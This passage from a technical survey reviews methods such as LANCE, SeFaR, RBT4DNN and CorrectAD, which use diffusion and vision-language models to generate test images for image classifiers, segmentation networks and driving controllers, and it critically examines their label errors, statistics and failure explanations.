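LANCE, whose image-editing step appeared above, was an early method that used language to choose the edits automatically. Prabhu and colleagues use a captioning model to describe a labelled photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the domain (for instance, from a photo to a painting). A filter discards any edit too close in meaning to the label, so a picture labelled "dog" can't turn into one of a cat. The diffusion model redraws the photograph to fit the new caption, and a second filter removes images that don't match the edit.

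Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model, LLaMA-7B, on about 600 example edits generated by GPT-3.5. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a correction AB that is added to it, where A is a tall, narrow matrix and B a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and A has 8 columns, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

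LANCE's main measure is the accuracy on the generated set minus the accuracy on the original set. Prabhu and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 50 photographs from each of 15 classes in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They chose classes for which classifiers tend to rely on an object's surroundings. The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were correct.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Reconstructed without an edit | Random word changed | LANCE edit | Change from original to LANCE |
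|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 | −5.8 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 | −6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 | −4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 | −8.0 |

Accuracy barely fell on photographs that the same diffusion model reconstructed without an edit, so redrawing alone doesn't explain the drops. Wrong labels might explain more. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95 percent. With λ at 5 percent, the inequality above guarantees a real drop of only about 1 point for ResNet-50, 1.4 for ViT-B and 3 for CLIP, and none for ConvNeXt. This is the worst case, and 50 images give only a rough estimate of λ, but the measured drops are still close to the method's labelling error.

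Some edits made labels wrong in ways that a word filter can't easily catch. For the ImageNet class "space bar", the edit from "typewriter" to "stapler" passed the filter, although staplers have no space bar.

The individual findings are more useful than the averages. One classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed when the huskies were replaced with schnauzers, presumably because its training data had few schnauzers pulling sleds. On average, editing the background changed the classifiers' confidence in the correct class most, followed by changing the domain. But this measure counts increases in confidence as well as decreases, and raters judged background edits the least successful because the edits sometimes altered the wrong part of the image.

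All of this work concerns ImageNet classifiers rather than controllers. The label "dog sled" stays correct under almost any change of scenery, but an edit that shifts the kerb by half a metre changes the correct steering angle, and one that adds a pedestrian as a new "object" can change the correct action from driving on to braking. Edits that turn the photo into a painting would also be of little use for testing driving software.

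### Stronger edits and weaker labels

LANCE's edits stay close to the original photograph. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, November 2026) drops the photograph and keeps only its label. The method starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and has a language model propose ten changes, each a new object, property or setting. A diffusion model generates one image per caption, and an object detector rejects images in which it finds no dragonfly. The method then picks the image on which a weak classifier has the highest loss, keeps its caption, and adds another change, for up to three rounds.

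Average accuracy across four classifiers was 77 percent after one round, 50 percent after two and 24 percent after three. Three rounds took 1.7 minutes per image, compared with 19 minutes for a single LANCE edit. Accuracy fell by no more than one point on generated images of the same classes with no added changes, so the classifiers can cope with generated images. This control is less informative about the later rounds, because a generator is more likely to make mistakes when a prompt contains four elements instead of one.

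The labels are also less reliable. People checked 699 images that the detector had not filtered. The detector accepted 79 images in which they did not see the labelled object and rejected 99 in which they did. Sivakumar and colleagues report a precision of 84 percent for the detector, so about one in six accepted images had the wrong label.

Searching for the hardest image can make missing objects a bigger problem. About five images per ImageNet photograph passed the detector in the first round. If each has a 16 percent chance of lacking the object, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the five lacks it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent. An image without a dragonfly is likely to produce a high loss for the label "dragonfly", so the search may favour captions that make the generator leave the object out. Any search for failures has this problem, including a search for fog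 prompts that confuse a lane-keeping network.

The method tries to keep captions plausible by discarding those with high perplexity, a score that rises as a language model assigns lower probability to the words. One caption that passed described a dragonfly "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets", which is fluent but describes a scene no camera will record. The hardest changes often added an object, such as a hot-air balloon. If a picture shows a balloon and a dragonfly, a classifier that answers "balloon" is marked wrong only because the test allows one answer.

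In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied caption edits to 10,000 test images based on SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset with a class for every pixel. They described the perception task to a language model and asked which parts of each caption could change without changing the labels. Colours and weather could change, but the presence of cars and pedestrians could not. ControlNet then generated new images from the edited captions and the edges of the originals, and DeepLabV3, a ConvNet-based segmentation network, had to label them.

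The network's accuracy fell from 99 to 90 percent on road pixels and from 97 to 87 percent on vehicles. Errors on pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points. Human raters checked 100 of the images. They confirmed the road in 98.9 percent and the vehicles in every case on which they agreed, but pedestrians in only 11 of 13 cases. Missing pedestrians could therefore account for roughly 15 of the 34 points, although 13 cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Accuracy fell most on pavements, from 97 to 38 percent, but the raters did not check those. The edge map doesn't specify what lies beyond a kerb, so the generator may have replaced some pavements with grass or road.

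The same study shows how much the choice of sample affects λ. On ImageNet, raters found that 99.7 percent of randomly chosen images kept their label, but only 82.7 percent of the images that the classifier ResNet18 got wrong did. These figures are hard to reconcile, because ResNet18 misclassified 53 percent of all the generated images. If 17 percent of those had lost their label, at least 9 percent of all the images had, compared with 0.3 percent in the random sample. The raters answered different types of question about the two samples, which may explain part of the gap. The lower figure is the relevant one for a tester because it describes the images that would go into a list of failures.

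Baresi and colleagues also redrew each ImageNet photograph five times. All five versions caused an error for a third of the photographs, only some did for 42 percent, and none did for a quarter.

### Drawing streets from segmentation maps

When a segmentation map guides the generator, the same map can serve as the ground truth for testing a segmentation network on the generated image. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues used this in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) to test whether scores on generated images predict scores on real ones.

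They trained a ControlNet for Stable Diffusion on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with hand-made segmentation maps, without images of bad weather. To generate a test image, they took a map from the Cityscapes validation set, automatically captioned the matching photograph, and added "in fog", "in rain", "in snow", "in night" or "in india" to the caption. Each image took about four seconds to generate on an ordinary graphics card.

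They then scored each of 40 segmentation networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, on the generated images and separately on real photographs of the same condition. Each score is the mean intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area, as in the ControlNet evaluation above) across the classes. The real photographs came from ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and from the Indian Driving Dataset.

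The next table shows the correlation across the 40 networks between the generated and real scores. The last column uses only the road class.

| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Larger model (SDXL) | Road class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The natural baseline is the scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, which a tester already has. In fog, these predicted the real scores about as well (correlation 0.78) as scores on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. At night, the correlation for the generated images was more than twice as high as for the Cityscapes photographs. The generated images were therefore most useful where the condition differed most from the training data. A GAN trained on real pictures of night, rain and snow reached 0.81 to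 0.84, slightly less than Stable Diffusion without any such pictures. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result.

These correlations are mainly useful for choosing between networks. Suppose three networks score 60, 50 and 40 on real night images and 40, 30 and 20 on generated ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every generated score is 20 points too low. So a high correlation is little help in estimating how often a network will fail at night, and no help in judging whether its failure on a particular image is genuine. Loiseau and colleagues therefore propose the test as a first step, to discard weak prototypes before validating the rest on real data.

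The results for single classes are weaker. For roads in rain the correlation was 0.57, so the generated scores account for about a third of the variation in the real ones. For walls in fog it was 0.03, and for bicycles in India it was slightly negative. Loiseau and colleagues point out that bicycles are rare in the Indian images, which makes that figure unreliable. But a planner that uses only the road area and the positions of other road users depends on a few classes, and a good average over 19 classes doesn't guarantee good predictions for those few.

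The prompt also can't change the street layout, so a generated "Indian" street has the layout of a Cityscapes street, with vehicles where the map has them. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) notes that the tests ControlNet can generate also depend on what its training pairs of images and maps cover.

Snow can hide what the labels describe. If the map marks a pavement and the generator covers it with snow, the correct label is still "pavement". ACDC's annotators consulted pictures of the same place in clear weather to see what lay under the snow, and they marked ambiguous areas separately. The maps used by Loiseau and colleagues come from clear scenes, so they also record what lies under the snow, but they have no category for ambiguous areas. A network that labels a smooth white surface as open ground is therefore counted as wrong, even when nobody could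 tell from the picture what is underneath.

Loiseau and colleagues also used inpainting to add 42 kinds of object that no Cityscapes class covers, including armchairs, bathtubs and zebras, to street scenes. They measured whether the networks became less certain where the objects appeared, using a separate segmentation model to extract each object's outline as the correct answer. On 656 images that people had selected for realism, the networks' detection scores correlated at about 0.8 with their scores on real photographs of unexpected objects. The correlation was lower across the 23,040 unselected images. The networks responded to inpainted ordinary cars much as they did to real cars, which suggests that the unfamiliar objects, not the inpainting, caused the uncertainty.

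### Testing against a written requirement

A map or a source photograph supplies one exact answer, but many driving decisions have several acceptable outputs, and engineers write down only what the system must not do. Requirements-based testing expresses each such rule as a precondition p, which describes a scene, and a postcondition q, which restricts the output. The network π fails on an image õ if p(õ) is true and q(π(õ)) is false.

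Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, ran an open-loop test of an end-to-end controller, a network that turns a single camera image into a steering angle and an acceleration. One of their rules is that the network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The postcondition, that the acceleration output is zero or negative, is simple to check.

The precondition is harder because no formula over pixels expresses "in the same lane", so Mozumder and colleagues trained a generator to learn the phrase from examples. They used 10,885 images from the driving simulator CARLA, each with a scene graph, a list of relations such as "this car is in that lane" or "this car is 7 to 10 metres away". A program followed the relations outwards from the test car and translated them into fixed phrases. "Within 10 metres" covers three of the distance bands: under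 4 metres, 4 to 7, and 7 to 10.

They kept the images that satisfied the precondition, captioned each one with that precondition, and fine-tuned the text-to-image model Flux on these pairs with LoRA, which took about 80 minutes on one GPU. They then generated 1,000 test images by prompting the fine-tuned model with the same caption and fresh noise, and repeated the experiment ten times. Without fine-tuning, Flux had generated plausible traffic from the same caption, but with cars facing the wrong way and the camera at varying heights.

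The driving network obeyed the rule on fewer than 90 percent of the images. The rule applies only when a vehicle is within 10 metres, so accelerating doesn't violate it if the generator draws the car at 12 metres. The tester therefore has to know how many images really show a vehicle within 10 metres before attributing failures to the network. Across seven driving rules, classifiers trained to recognise the phrases judged that the images matched their preconditions 82 percent of the time on average, with a range of 65 to 97 percent.

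Distance is hard to estimate from one image. For a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 900 pixels wide, a car 1.7 metres wide at a distance of 9.5 metres spans about 81 pixels. A car 1.9 metres wide at 10.5 metres also spans about 81 pixels, but only the first car triggers the rule.

Such errors can produce false failures. Another rule requires the network to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11 percent of the images produced a failure, and Mozumder and colleagues examined 30 of these. All 30 showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The team suspected that the generator had not learned the exact distance, so they removed from its training set the pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and generated 1,000 new images. Only one produced a failure, and it did not meet the rule's precondition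 either.

This affects how to interpret their overall result, a false positive rate below 11.5 percent for every rule. They calculate it as a share of all tests:

false positive rate = (1 − share of failures that match the precondition) × (1 − share of tests passed)

For the green-light rule, every failure the researchers checked was false, so the first factor was 1 and the rate equaled the whole failure rate of 11.3 percent. An engineer reading a list of failures cares only about the first factor.

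A failure can also reveal a fault in the requirement. A third rule required braking whenever a red or yellow light controlled the lane, and the network violated it very often. In the failing images, the light was far down the road. *RBT4DNN* suggests adding a distance, such as 25 metres, to the rule. The method is most convincing as a way to find such gaps, because the failing image shows the engineer a case that the written rule doesn't account for. *SeFaR* (2026), a later tool, also tests networks on semantic features of this kind.

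### From a single image to a controller

The 10-metre rule comes from a Virginia law against following too closely. Mozumder and colleagues made the rule apply in fewer situations than the law and require less, so that any network that breaks the rule also breaks the law. Whether this holds depends on how fast the cars are moving, which a single image doesn't show. Virginia's guidance defines a safe gap as two to four seconds of travel, and 10 metres is two seconds at 18 km/h. In a slow queue that is starting to move, a driver 9 metres behind the next car can accelerate gently without breaking the two-second rule.

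Satisfying the rule doesn't show the controller is safe, either. Suppose the car is 8 metres behind a stationary vehicle, approaching at 5 metres per second, and the network outputs zero acceleration on every frame. The network passes each single-image test, but the car hits the vehicle after 1.6 seconds. Conversely, wrongly accelerating on one frame may do no harm, just like a brief steering error.

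When the perception model h is separate, its output affects the car only through the controller g, which uses only some of it. If h labels a strip of pavement as road, the car may drive onto it or never go near it, and a score averaged over pixels is the same in both cases. DeepLabV3's poor result on pavements is a reason to examine the planner, but it doesn't show that any car would have left the road.

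*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests use situations that a skilled driver reached. Editing the weather in a photograph of such a situation leaves the car in the middle of its lane, so the test never shows a snowy road from half a metre too far to the left.

Better scoring can narrow the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for driving systems on both kinds of benchmark. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. A score that combines collisions, staying on the road and progress along the route had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight systems. Even so, the system with the best collision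 score fell from third place to fifth in closed-loop driving, where slow driving loses points. The combined score also needs a four-second planned path and a recording of the surrounding traffic, and a generated still image has no such recording.

Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which open-loop testing, which takes fewer resources, is good enough. They used an algorithm that learns rules from a scenario's attributes, such as road type and speed. Across more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted agreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests with a probability above 71 percent, so they could not use open-loop results to decide which closed-loop runs to skip.

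## Vision-language models that propose conditions and describe failures

In the tests of written driving requirements, people had to look through failing images to notice that the red lights were far down the road. A vision-language model (VLM) can do some of that looking. Language models and VLMs can propose conditions to test, describe what changed in the images on which a network failed, and choose the next round of tests. Mistakes have different consequences in each of these tasks. A poor proposal wastes a few test images, while a wrong description can send an engineer looking for a weakness that the network doesn't have.

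### A list of conditions written in advance

A language model can propose conditions from a description of the task alone. In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS to write about 10,000 descriptions of camera faults and bad weather, including motion blur, ice and lens distortion. GPT-OSS also set how strongly to alter the picture for each one. Stable Diffusion 2.1 then redrew camera frames from a small wheeled robot, starting from a partly noised copy of each frame, as in SDEdit, and CLIP discarded results that didn't match their descriptions. This turned 796 frames into about 350,000.

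The network under test had to locate the centre of the lane. On ordinary frames its R², the share of the variation in lane position that its predictions account for, was about 0.85. In low light, rain and fog it was mostly between 0.755 and 0.840. Pasandideh and Rettberg also report that the root-mean-square error rose by up to 99 percent. These results are hard to reconcile, because doubling the error on the same labels would lower R² from 0.85 to about 0.4.

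The highest error came from a condition called "slight fog", while another fog condition was among the mildest, so a condition's name is a poor guide to its difficulty. In some of the worst cases, the generated fog hid the lane markings almost entirely, so the network may have had too little information to find the lane. GPT-OSS wrote its descriptions before the tests, so the failures did not influence them.

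### Trees of features that should not matter

*SeFaR* does revise its list as results come in. Mozumder, who led the earlier work on requirements, developed it with colleagues at the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and NASA Ames. Its requirements have the same form, with a precondition p and a postcondition q.

A domain expert first lists features that should make no difference to the requirement and arranges them in trees:

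- vehicle in front: type, colour, other
- type: truck, bus, sedan, other
- colour: black, green, blue, other
- background: natural, man-made, other
- weather: dust storm, strong winds, sun glare

Some branches exclude each other, such as truck and bus, while others can occur together, such as natural and man-made background elements. The "Other" branch leaves room for features that the expert didn't think of. A test can also combine branches, for example to produce a green truck.

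The expert has to leave out any feature that affects the rule's precondition. Suppose a rule forbids overtaking a stopped school bus. If the editor turns the bus into a sedan, the rule no longer applies, so overtaking is not a failure.

Let Δ(o, f) be the image o after an edit to the feature f. The network π is robust if, for every image o and every feature f in the trees,

[p(o) ⇒ q(π(o))] ⇒ [p(Δ(o, f)) ⇒ q(π(Δ(o, f)))]

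where ⇒ means "if … then". In words, a network that obeys the requirement on the original image must also obey it after the edit. Read literally, the formula counts a network as obeying on any original that doesn't meet the precondition, because the requirement doesn't apply there. *SeFaR* avoids this problem by starting only from images that meet the precondition and on which the network's output is correct.

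### From edited images to named features

Each round of *SeFaR* has two parts. The first edits images and checks the network:

1. Choose a feature f, starting at the top of a tree.
2. For each original image o, tell an instruction editor to change f and keep everything else. Repeat this ten times with different random noise.
3. Run the network on each edited image õ. If the output violates q, save the pair (o, õ).

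The editor is a version of Qwen-Image-Edit. ChatGPT writes the editor's command and a list of changes to avoid. Step 3 checks only the postcondition, on the assumption that the edited image still meets the precondition.

The second part looks for what the failing images have in common:

1. Show each saved pair to a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and ask which of the features listed under f changed.
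2. If the tree has an open slot, also ask for any other change related to f.
3. Convert each answer into a list of 768 numbers with a language network that gives phrases of similar meaning similar numbers, and group nearby answers.
4. Keep the largest groups as likely explanations, together with their images.

Grouping is necessary because the VLM describes the same change in different words. For example, "Blue", "blue" and "Dark Blue" go into one group. The next round targets the named features, drops features that caused no failures, and gives low priority to those that caused few. The process stops when it has covered the trees or reached the user's limit.

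For the earlier rule against accelerating when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead, the editor replaced that vehicle in the first round. The VLM compared the failing images with their originals for changes in colour and type, and in the next round the editor changed only one of these at a time. The VLM named green, blue and teal among the failing colour edits. The expert had already listed green and blue, so only teal went into the open slot. The editor then tested the colours individually. Among vehicle types, changing the vehicle to a truck caused the most failures.

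### Results on roads, campus paths and Mars

*SeFaR* tests three networks. The first is the simulated car's controller from the earlier requirements study, with its seven driving rules. The second detects pedestrians and traffic cones for an experimental NASA rover on a campus. The third labels terrain in greyscale photographs from Mars rovers and has to find big rocks. For each requirement, the team started with 100 images and edited each ten times per feature, which gave 1,000 tests per feature.

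Models fine-tuned on pictures from the simulator or the rover generated the original images for the car and the campus rover. Only the Mars tests started from real photographs.

The next table gives the share of edits that violated the requirement.

| Requirement | Edit | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate with a vehicle within 10 m ahead | Vehicle to green | 39.7 |
| | Vehicle to blue | 11.3 |
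| | Vehicle to truck | 10.5 |
| | Vehicle to green truck | 25.5 |
| Accelerate at a green light with a clear road | Whole background | 63.7 |
| | Lighting only | 19.2 |
| Don't steer left in the leftmost lane outside an intersection | Whole background | 90.3 |
| | Lighting only | 29.1 |
| | Traffic-light pole only | 26.7 |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3 |
| Don't steer left with a vehicle within 7 m in the left lane | Whole background | 85.6 |
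| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4 |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0 |

Across all tests, 16.3 percent failed. According to classifiers and, for Mars, a VLM, 93.4 percent of the edited images still met their preconditions. The lowest figure for a whole-background edit was 84.3 percent, for the green-light rule. Even if every mismatched image had counted as a failure, at least 48 of the 63.7 percentage points would remain.

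The precondition doesn't cover every case, though. Editing the background might also bend the road slightly to the left, so that a car in the leftmost lane has to steer left to stay on it. Such an image still meets the precondition and counts as a failure. This might help explain why editing the whole background caused failures 90 percent of the time, while editing only the lighting or only the traffic-light pole caused them less than 30 percent of the time.

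Several combinations produced no failures. Editing the whole background never caused a violation of four of the seven driving rules, including the 10-metre rule, and editing surface elements on Mars never caused the network to miss a big rock. Broad edits to the Martian weather also caused no failures, but some edits that specified a dust storm did. Most of the broad weather edits had shown strong winds, so the 1,000 images included few examples of the other kinds of weather in the tree.

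If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But ten edits of each of 100 photographs are not 1,000 independent tests, because edits of the same photograph resemble each other. If only the 100 photographs count as independent, the limit is about 3 percent, and it applies only to the mixture of edits that the editor happened to produce.

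### Whether a common feature is a cause

Of the image pairs that the VLM compared for the 10-metre rule, 69 percent fell into the group for blue. An engineer might conclude that blue cars confuse the network. But the VLM saw only pairs in which the network had failed, and a colour that the editor uses often will be common among the failures even if it has no effect. By Bayes' rule,

P(failure | blue) = P(blue | failure) · P(failure) / P(blue)

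and the failing pairs supply only P(blue | failure). To find P(blue), the tester also has to know how often the edited car was blue when the network passed.

The table below shows two invented sets of 1,000 colour edits. In both, the network fails on 100 images, and 69 of those show a blue car.

| | Editor often chooses blue | Editor seldom chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, failed | 69 | 69 |
| Blue, passed | 621 | 131 |
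| Other colour, failed | 31 | 31 |
| Other colour, passed | 279 | 769 |
| Blue share of failures | 69% | 69% |
| Failure rate for blue | 10% | 34.5% |
| Failure rate for other colours | 10% | 3.9% |

Blue cars cause failures as often as other cars in the left-hand column, and about nine times as often in the right-hand column. The description of the failing images is the same in both cases. A tester can tell the two cases apart by running the same VLM on the passing pairs, or on a random sample of them.

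The later rounds of *SeFaR* provide better evidence because they set the colour deliberately and count how often the network fails. The network failed on 11.3 percent of the edits to blue and 39.7 percent of the edits to green, so blue was much less harmful than green even though it covered 69 percent of the failing pairs. Background edits to the same originals, made with the same editor, never violated this rule. Redrawing alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, and there is good evidence that the instruction to make the car green affects this network.

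It is less certain that the colour itself is responsible. An editor that paints a car green may also make it smaller or move it, and the network might then accelerate because the car looks further away. The VLM might not report this, because its instructions restrict it to changes related to the chosen feature.

Testing combined changes requires even more comparisons. *SeFaR* concludes that combining changes amplifies the network's weaknesses, citing the 51.3 percent failure rate for lighting plus a traffic-light pole. If the two changes acted independently, the expected rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.291)(1 − 0.267), or 48 percent, so there is little sign of amplification. In another combination, a green truck caused fewer failures than the green edit alone.

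*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into its tests of VLMs. It changes an image, the question about it, or both, and attributes a failure to the combination only after testing each change alone. This check rejected 22.5 percent of the suspected joint failures.

### Testing a description on successes as well

Some tools apply the same principle to recorded images. *HiBug2* (2025) tags images with descriptions, then searches for combinations of tags with a high error rate. Because it uses the error rate within each group, a tag doesn't stand out just for being common. The number of combinations is a problem. On a set of object-detection images, *HiBug2* produced 3,666 groups, many too general to explain much.

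Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, an Apple project, use whole phrases instead, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". A language model proposes some phrases from general knowledge, and others come from a VLM's captions of objects in the dataset. The VLM then scores how well each phrase fits each object, whether or not the detector got that object right. The score compares the strength of the VLM's two possible answers:

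c = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

where "yes" and "no" stand for the model's raw scores for those words. The tool keeps a phrase only if the detector's error rises as c rises. "Very distant cars" failed this test because the errors showed no consistent trend.

Zhang and colleagues compared the results with 21 kinds of detection failure defined by experts. About three-quarters of their tool's 102 phrases matched an expert category (precision 0.74), and the phrases covered nine-tenths of the categories (recall 0.90). *HiBug2* had a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.71. Two features of the comparison probably inflate both tools' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was used both to help write the phrases and to check whether they matched the categories. The benchmark also replaces every prediction outside the experts' categories with the correct answer, so the data contain far fewer unrelated errors than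 a real test would.

A trend in recorded images doesn't prove a cause. Bicycles behind pedestrians, for example, may also be smaller, darker or closer to the edge of the picture, and any of these could explain a failure. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which tests image generators, notes that fixed datasets make it hard to isolate the factor behind a failure, while a tester who writes the prompts can change one attribute at a time. Testers can therefore use phrases from recorded failures to choose what to change, then make deliberate edits to test whether it matters.

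Human reviewers can catch failure descriptions that don't fit the image. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) tests six VLM driving systems on scenes with roadworks, where they failed in 70 to 82 percent of scenarios. A program searched the failed cases for unusual arrangements of objects, and people checked these and reduced them to eight patterns. However, a reviewer who sees only failed cases can't tell how often the same pattern occurs when the system succeeds.

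### Choosing the next tests from results

In one system that Song and colleagues describe, a prompt describes the driving scenario and its adjustable parameters, and a language model supplies the starting values. After each simulation, a VLM receives key frames and the result, and proposes new values. The loop ends at a crash or after a set number of trials. Unlike *SeFaR*, which works down a tree, this search can change several parameters at once. However, it produces only a single crash and doesn't estimate how often similar settings lead to one.

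Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, use failures to decide which training videos to generate. Their failures are cases in which an end-to-end planner's intended path would hit something in recorded traffic. The system, which uses GPT-4o, works in steps:

- GPT-4o receives the video with the planner's output drawn on it and assigns the failure to a category.
- Given that category, it describes the cause in more detail.
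- A language model turns the description into a request for new data.
- The system finds training scenes whose captions resemble the request and takes their road layouts and boxes.
- A diffusion model generates new videos from these layouts and captions, and the planner trains on them.

Over three rounds, the planner's average collision rate on the nuScenes driving dataset fell from 0.26 to 0.19 percent. An experiment with parts of the system removed shows that choosing data according to the failures helped. The rate was 0.35 percent with randomly duplicated training data, 0.31 with generated video but no failure analysis, 0.29 with the analysis alone, and 0.19 with both.

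The explanations could still be wrong. Ma and colleagues measured how far they were in meaning from explanations by human experts. Asking in two steps reduced this distance from 4.72 to 3.49. In their example from a rainy scene, the experts and both versions of GPT-4o all blamed a slippery road that reduced the car's grip. But the test only compares a planned path with the recorded positions of other road users, so grip can't affect the result. The rain could have affected the planner only through the images. An explanation can therefore misstate the cause even if it agrees with the experts and leads to useful training data.

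The choice of data also depends on where the failures come from. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that *CorrectAD* and a similar system, CurricuVLM, identify failures from existing driving data or from the driving system's behavior on it. Such a loop refines the search around known scenes and may never reach a condition missing from the recordings.

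*VILTA* (2026) uses a VLM to alter the paths of other vehicles during training, which makes the traffic more dangerous but doesn't change the weather or the look of the scene. It edits one vehicle at a time, and it uses fixed rules to select the threatening vehicle, so the VLM chooses only the new path.

When a test builds on an earlier failure, any new failure may have a different cause, even if both are collisions. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a failure in a driving simulator and uses a language model to vary the weather, traffic and route. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle in the car's path, but a language model given only the type of failure produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light.

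Cao and colleagues give the language model a description of the mechanism to preserve and use it only to propose scenarios. Fixed rules turn each proposal into a valid scenario, the simulator runs it, and people check whether it preserves the mechanism. Compared with a language model alone, this raised the share of scenarios that clearly preserved the mechanism by 6.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Including borderline cases, the gain was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). These gains are modest, but dividing the work this way limits the damage from a mistaken explanation, because a scenario needs more than a fluent explanation to pass.

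### How well VLMs read driving images

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Cases Detection in Motion Prediction by Vision-Language Foundation Models*, ran an early test of whether a VLM can spot difficult situations before any network fails on them. They showed GPT-4V images from six cameras at three moments of recorded driving, along with a top-down map, and had it rank the road users by how hard their movements would be to predict. They compared its ranking with the actual errors of a prediction network called UniAD.

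GPT-4V did better than over 90 percent of random rankings, but the agreement was weak. Its Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.140, so it put about 57 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That was the best score among seven combinations of inputs and prompts, and the other six scored between 0.015 and 0.074. On the same measure, the errors of a second prediction network did not correlate with UniAD's, so difficulty seems to depend on the network. A VLM given no information about the network under test can flag unusual traffic, but can't be expected to predict that network's failures.

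Newer models still have trouble using the image. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open VLMs yes-or-no questions about driving, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They also added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and repeated the questions. The table shows the results for the weather questions.

| Model | Correct (%) | Accuracy when "yes" is right minus accuracy when "no" is right (points) | Answers that changed with the weather (%) | Correct on negated questions (%) |
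|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | +29.5 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | −42.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | +2.0 | 39.3 | 48.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | +18.4 | 27.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | −6.2 | 34.2 | 73.4 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | −7.0 | 32.6 | 44.2 |

Moondream leans heavily towards "yes" and SmolVLM towards "no", whatever the picture shows. On average, only 29 percent of answers changed when the weather did. An unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong, because the right answer to some questions, such as whether there is a car ahead, stays the same in fog. Five of the six models scored near or below chance on questions containing "not". All six were more accurate at night than on clear days, probably because "yes" is often the right answer to questions about headlights and caution after dark. Models often still gave confident driving advice when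 shown a blank picture instead of the road.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model that describes changes for *SeFaR* and scores phrases in *GH-ESD*, was the best of the six on negation. Naming the new colour of a car with both images in view is probably easier than deciding whether to overtake in rain. But Qwen2.5-VL 7B did badly at judging distance in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026), which tested VLMs on simple overhead pictures of a simulated motorway. When asked whether the vehicle ahead was close, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.502, where guessing gives 0.5. If it judges distance as poorly in photographs, it would miss an edit that moves a car from 9 metres to 12, where the 10-metre rule no longer applies.

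Vision-language models also have trouble with fine differences in weather. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) found that models sometimes misread light fog that people easily recognise, and that in rain they often missed hazards such as a vehicle making a U-turn directly ahead. The model MiniCPM-o-2.6 reported a tram that wasn't there. *SeFaR* uses the same model to confirm that its edited Mars images still contain big rocks.

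A VLM's answer can depend more on the wording of the question than on the image. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) searched for small changes to the image, the instruction, or both that made four VLMs mislocate objects. Qwen3-VL 4B was more vulnerable to changes in the instruction, such as typing errors or synonyms, than to changes in the image. In 60 to 76 percent of assessments, people judged the altered inputs clear enough to do the task, so some failures came from inputs that were hard for people too. A tester who compares descriptions from two rounds should at least use the same wording for the question in both.

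### Blank images, repeats and votes

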